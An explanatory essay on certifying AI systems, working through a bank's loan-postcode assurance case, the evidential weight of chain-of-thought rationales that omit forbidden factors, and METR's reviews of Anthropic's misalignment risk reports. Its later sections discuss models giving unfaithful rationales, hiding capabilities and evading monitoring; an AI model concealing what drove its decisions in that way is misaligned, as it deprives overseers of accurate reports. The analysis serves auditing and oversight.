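*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of how companies can build such duties into their software. The records it discusses include the origin of the data, the training configuration, validation results and individual decisions made in use. Many of the studies propose a design or prototype, but fewer test one in realistic conditions.

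An AI system's records can be detailed and still lack the facts an assessor needs. A bank, for example, may have stored every score its system produced and still be unable to say which version of the model produced them. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) used 64 synthetic cases to test whether an AI agent's records could answer questions about a decision, such as who acted, on what authority and under which policy. A check that only looked for a log of the agent's steps wrongly declared the evidence sufficient in 75% of cases. A stricter check, which looked for each required fact, never made this error, although its average accuracy was only 56.25%. These percentages depend on how Solozobov built the cases, so they don't show how common the problem is.

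### Arguing that an explanation is good enough

*An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning in Safety-Critical Systems* (Ward and Habli, 2020) provides a template whose top claim is that the model is sufficiently interpretable for its intended context. The developer supports this claim by arguing that it used the right method and that it presents the results in the right format, for the right audience, in the right setting and at the right time.

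Suppose the bank wants to put explanations in its refusal letters. The reader is an applicant with no technical training, so a sentence saying how much more income they needed is more suitable than a chart of 40 features. The letter also arrives in time for an appeal. To support its claim about the method, the bank has to show that such sentences are true in a sample of refused applications.

The pattern requires the developer to decide who an explanation is for, but it doesn't set a threshold for "sufficiently", so the certifier still has to decide how many false sentences are too many. Its top claim is also about the explanation, so a bank could meet it perfectly without showing that its decisions ignore the postcode.

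### The loan case

The bank wants a certificate stating that an applicant's postcode does not affect loan decisions. As evidence, it offers an explanation that highlights income and debt, and the earlier test in which 300 postcode swaps changed no decisions. The auditor disregards the explanation because it missed an effect of the postcode on the score. The swap test is better evidence, but it included very few applicants close to the cut-off.

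The auditor therefore tests 400 applications from that group. Suppose that changing the postcode changes 12 of the decisions, or 3%, so the claim is false. If 2% of the bank's 50,000 yearly applicants are this close to the cut-off, the postcode decides the outcome for about 30 applicants a year (the 95% range is roughly 16 to 52). The random swaps were likely to miss this, because such cases make up only 0.06% of applications, and 300 swaps would find none about 84% of the time.

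The evidence supports the weaker claim that the postcode changes fewer than 1% of decisions, but a requirement that the postcode have no effect doesn't allow for 30 exceptions a year. So the bank adds a few lines of code that replace every applicant's postcode with the same fixed one before the model runs. Its new top claim is that the postcode an applicant enters can't change the decision in release 3.2 of the loan system. This claim follows if three subclaims are all true.

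| Subclaim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The postcode never reaches the model | The auditor's reading of the input code; 1,000 swaps that leave every score exactly the same | The postcode might get in by another route, such as a comments box |
| No later step uses the postcode | Inspection of the steps between score and decision | Staff who can overrule the model might look up the address |
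| The bank runs the system the auditor examined | Digital fingerprints of the model and code, compared with those of the live system | The bank could change the system between checks |

The swaps, which previously estimated how often the postcode mattered, now check that the auditor has read the code correctly. A single changed score would show that something is wrong.

If the certifier puts the chance that each subclaim is false at 1%, 2% and 1%, the chance that at least one is false is at most the sum, 4%, whether or not the doubts are independent. These figures are judgements rather than measurements, but the bank can use them to see where more evidence would help most. Hiding addresses from the staff who can overrule the model would probably reduce the doubt more than another thousand swaps would.

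The model can still infer the neighbourhood from other fields, and explanations can help the auditor find them. The auditor fits a decision tree to the model's outputs and finds a question about the applicant's bank branch near the top. The tree only approximates the model, so this doesn't show that the bank branch affects the real decisions, but it gives the auditor a good reason to test this by swapping the bank branch in the applications. Suppose this changes 9 decisions in 1,000. The bank has no good reason to consider the branch, so it fixes that field too and adds it to the claim.

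Property value is a harder case, because a bank can reasonably consider it when the property secures the loan. The certificate should therefore say that it covers the postcode and branch fields but not every sign of where someone lives, so that readers don't wrongly conclude that neighbourhood has no effect.

Someone could also object to the fixed postcode. The model learned from real postcodes, so it now scores everyone as if they lived in one place. If it scores that place badly, everyone's chances would fall. The bank has to repeat its accuracy tests with the fixed value and report the results for different groups, to support the separate claim that the system is still accurate enough to use.

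### What would void the certificate

The certificate applies to one named release, so it lapses when the bank changes the model, the input code or the later steps. How much work the bank must do to renew it depends on the change. If the bank only retrains the model, the code still blocks the postcode and branch, and rerunning the swaps takes little time. The auditor should also fit a new tree, because the retrained model may rely on a different field that reveals the neighbourhood. A new comments box on the application form would reopen the first subclaim. Raising the cut-off from 0.50 to 0.55 would not affect the claim about postcodes but would require new accuracy tests.

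The bank's original argument would have been much more fragile. It depended on how many people were close to the cut-off and how strongly the model used their postcodes, so either retraining the model or moving the cut-off would have invalidated it.

If the bank rents its model from another company, it can't assume that the certified configuration will stay fixed, as Lee and colleagues point out. The bank should get a contractual right to keep the tested version, or at least to hear about changes before they take effect. It can also automate some of the checks. Nirujan and colleagues describe systems that translate requirements into rules a computer can evaluate, then block an update if it fails a safety threshold or its origin can't be verified.

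### How much a silent rationale is worth

Suppose the bank later switches to a language model that writes its reasoning before each decision, and forbids it to consider marital status. In tests, the model's rationales list a forbidden factor as a reason in 25% of the cases where the factor affected the decision, the rate researchers found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with planted hints. They also list it in 1% of the cases where it had no effect. Before reading a rationale, the certifier estimates a 20% chance that marital status affected the decision.

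Consider 1,000 such decisions. Marital status affected 200 of them, and the rationale mentions this in 50 and is silent in 150. It had no effect on the other 800, of which 8 have a false admission and 792 a silent rationale. There are 942 silent rationales in total, so the chance that marital status affected a decision with a silent rationale is:

150 / (150 + 792) ≈ 16%

For a decision with an admission, it is:

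50 / (50 + 8) ≈ 86%

One silent rationale therefore lowers the probability only from 20% to 16%, while one admission raises it to 86%. An admission is a very good reason to rerun the model with the applicant's marital status changed, but silence gives little reason to do anything.

The result for a rationale that doesn't mention the factor depends heavily on the admission rate. If the model admitted using the factor in 90% of the cases where it used it, one rationale that didn't mention the factor would lower the probability that the model had used it to about 2.5%. The bank should therefore measure the rate on its own model and its own kind of application, since a rate measured on exam questions with planted hints may not apply there.

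A developer may reply that it has thousands of silent rationales. Suppose the model uses marital status in either all of ten similar applications or none of them, and the certifier again starts with a 20% probability that the model uses it. If the rationales were independent, each silent one would multiply the odds by 0.75 / 0.99, and ten would lower the probability to about 1.5%.

But the same model wrote all ten, and whatever keeps it from mentioning marital status in one is likely to do so in the others. In an extreme case, the 25% rate is an average over two kinds of model. A quarter of the models that use a forbidden factor always admit it, and three quarters never do, perhaps because their training discouraged such statements. The chance of ten silent rationales from a model that uses marital status is then 75%, the same as the chance of one. The probability stays at about 17%. (It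 is slightly higher than after one silent rationale because ten applications give a model that ignores marital status more chances to make a false admission.)

Real models probably fall somewhere between these two cases. To find out where, the bank can add the same factor to many applications and check whether the rationales that mention it are spread evenly or concentrated in one type of application. Until the bank has done this, the certifier should treat a thousand rationales that don't mention the factor as only slightly stronger evidence than a few.

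### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Developers of the largest models have begun to publish arguments that resemble assurance cases, and outsiders have begun to judge them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on the risk that its models are misaligned (pursue aims their developer didn't intend) and cause a catastrophe. The argument has eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong capabilities. Another is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Its four supporting subclaims cover experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, the training of the current models, and an assessment of their behaviour.

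Anthropic concluded that the risk was low. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, it raised its rating because of recently disclosed incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, but said its own arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". This caution is welcome, but it leaves a gap in the argument. If the incidents justify a higher rating, they should weaken at least one of the eight claims, and a certifier would want to know which.

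The report also contains a review by Claude. For this review, Anthropic gave an instance of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code. Such a review might find mistakes, but it can't count as independent because Mythos 5 is one of the models being assessed.

On 20 October, METR published an outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They relied entirely on the internal version of the risk report because Anthropic had engaged them before it introduced employee-like access. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during publication.

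Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

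METR has made similar distinctions before. In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), published in October 2025, METR drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews, and doubted that Anthropic's evaluations would reveal "instinctual" misaligned reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) accepted Anthropic's conclusion about the risks of automated AI research but found the evidence in the company's report insufficient. That autumn, METR had much greater access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

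The most useful part of the October review was METR's reasoning, which an auditor would leave out by reporting only "agree" or "disagree." METR accepted the conclusion mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and that reason weakens as models become more capable. Anthropic also lists sudden changes in capability as a limitation of its argument. A certificate issued on METR's grounds would therefore have to name the models it covered and lapse when Anthropic deployed a more capable one, even if the company kept all its safeguards in place.
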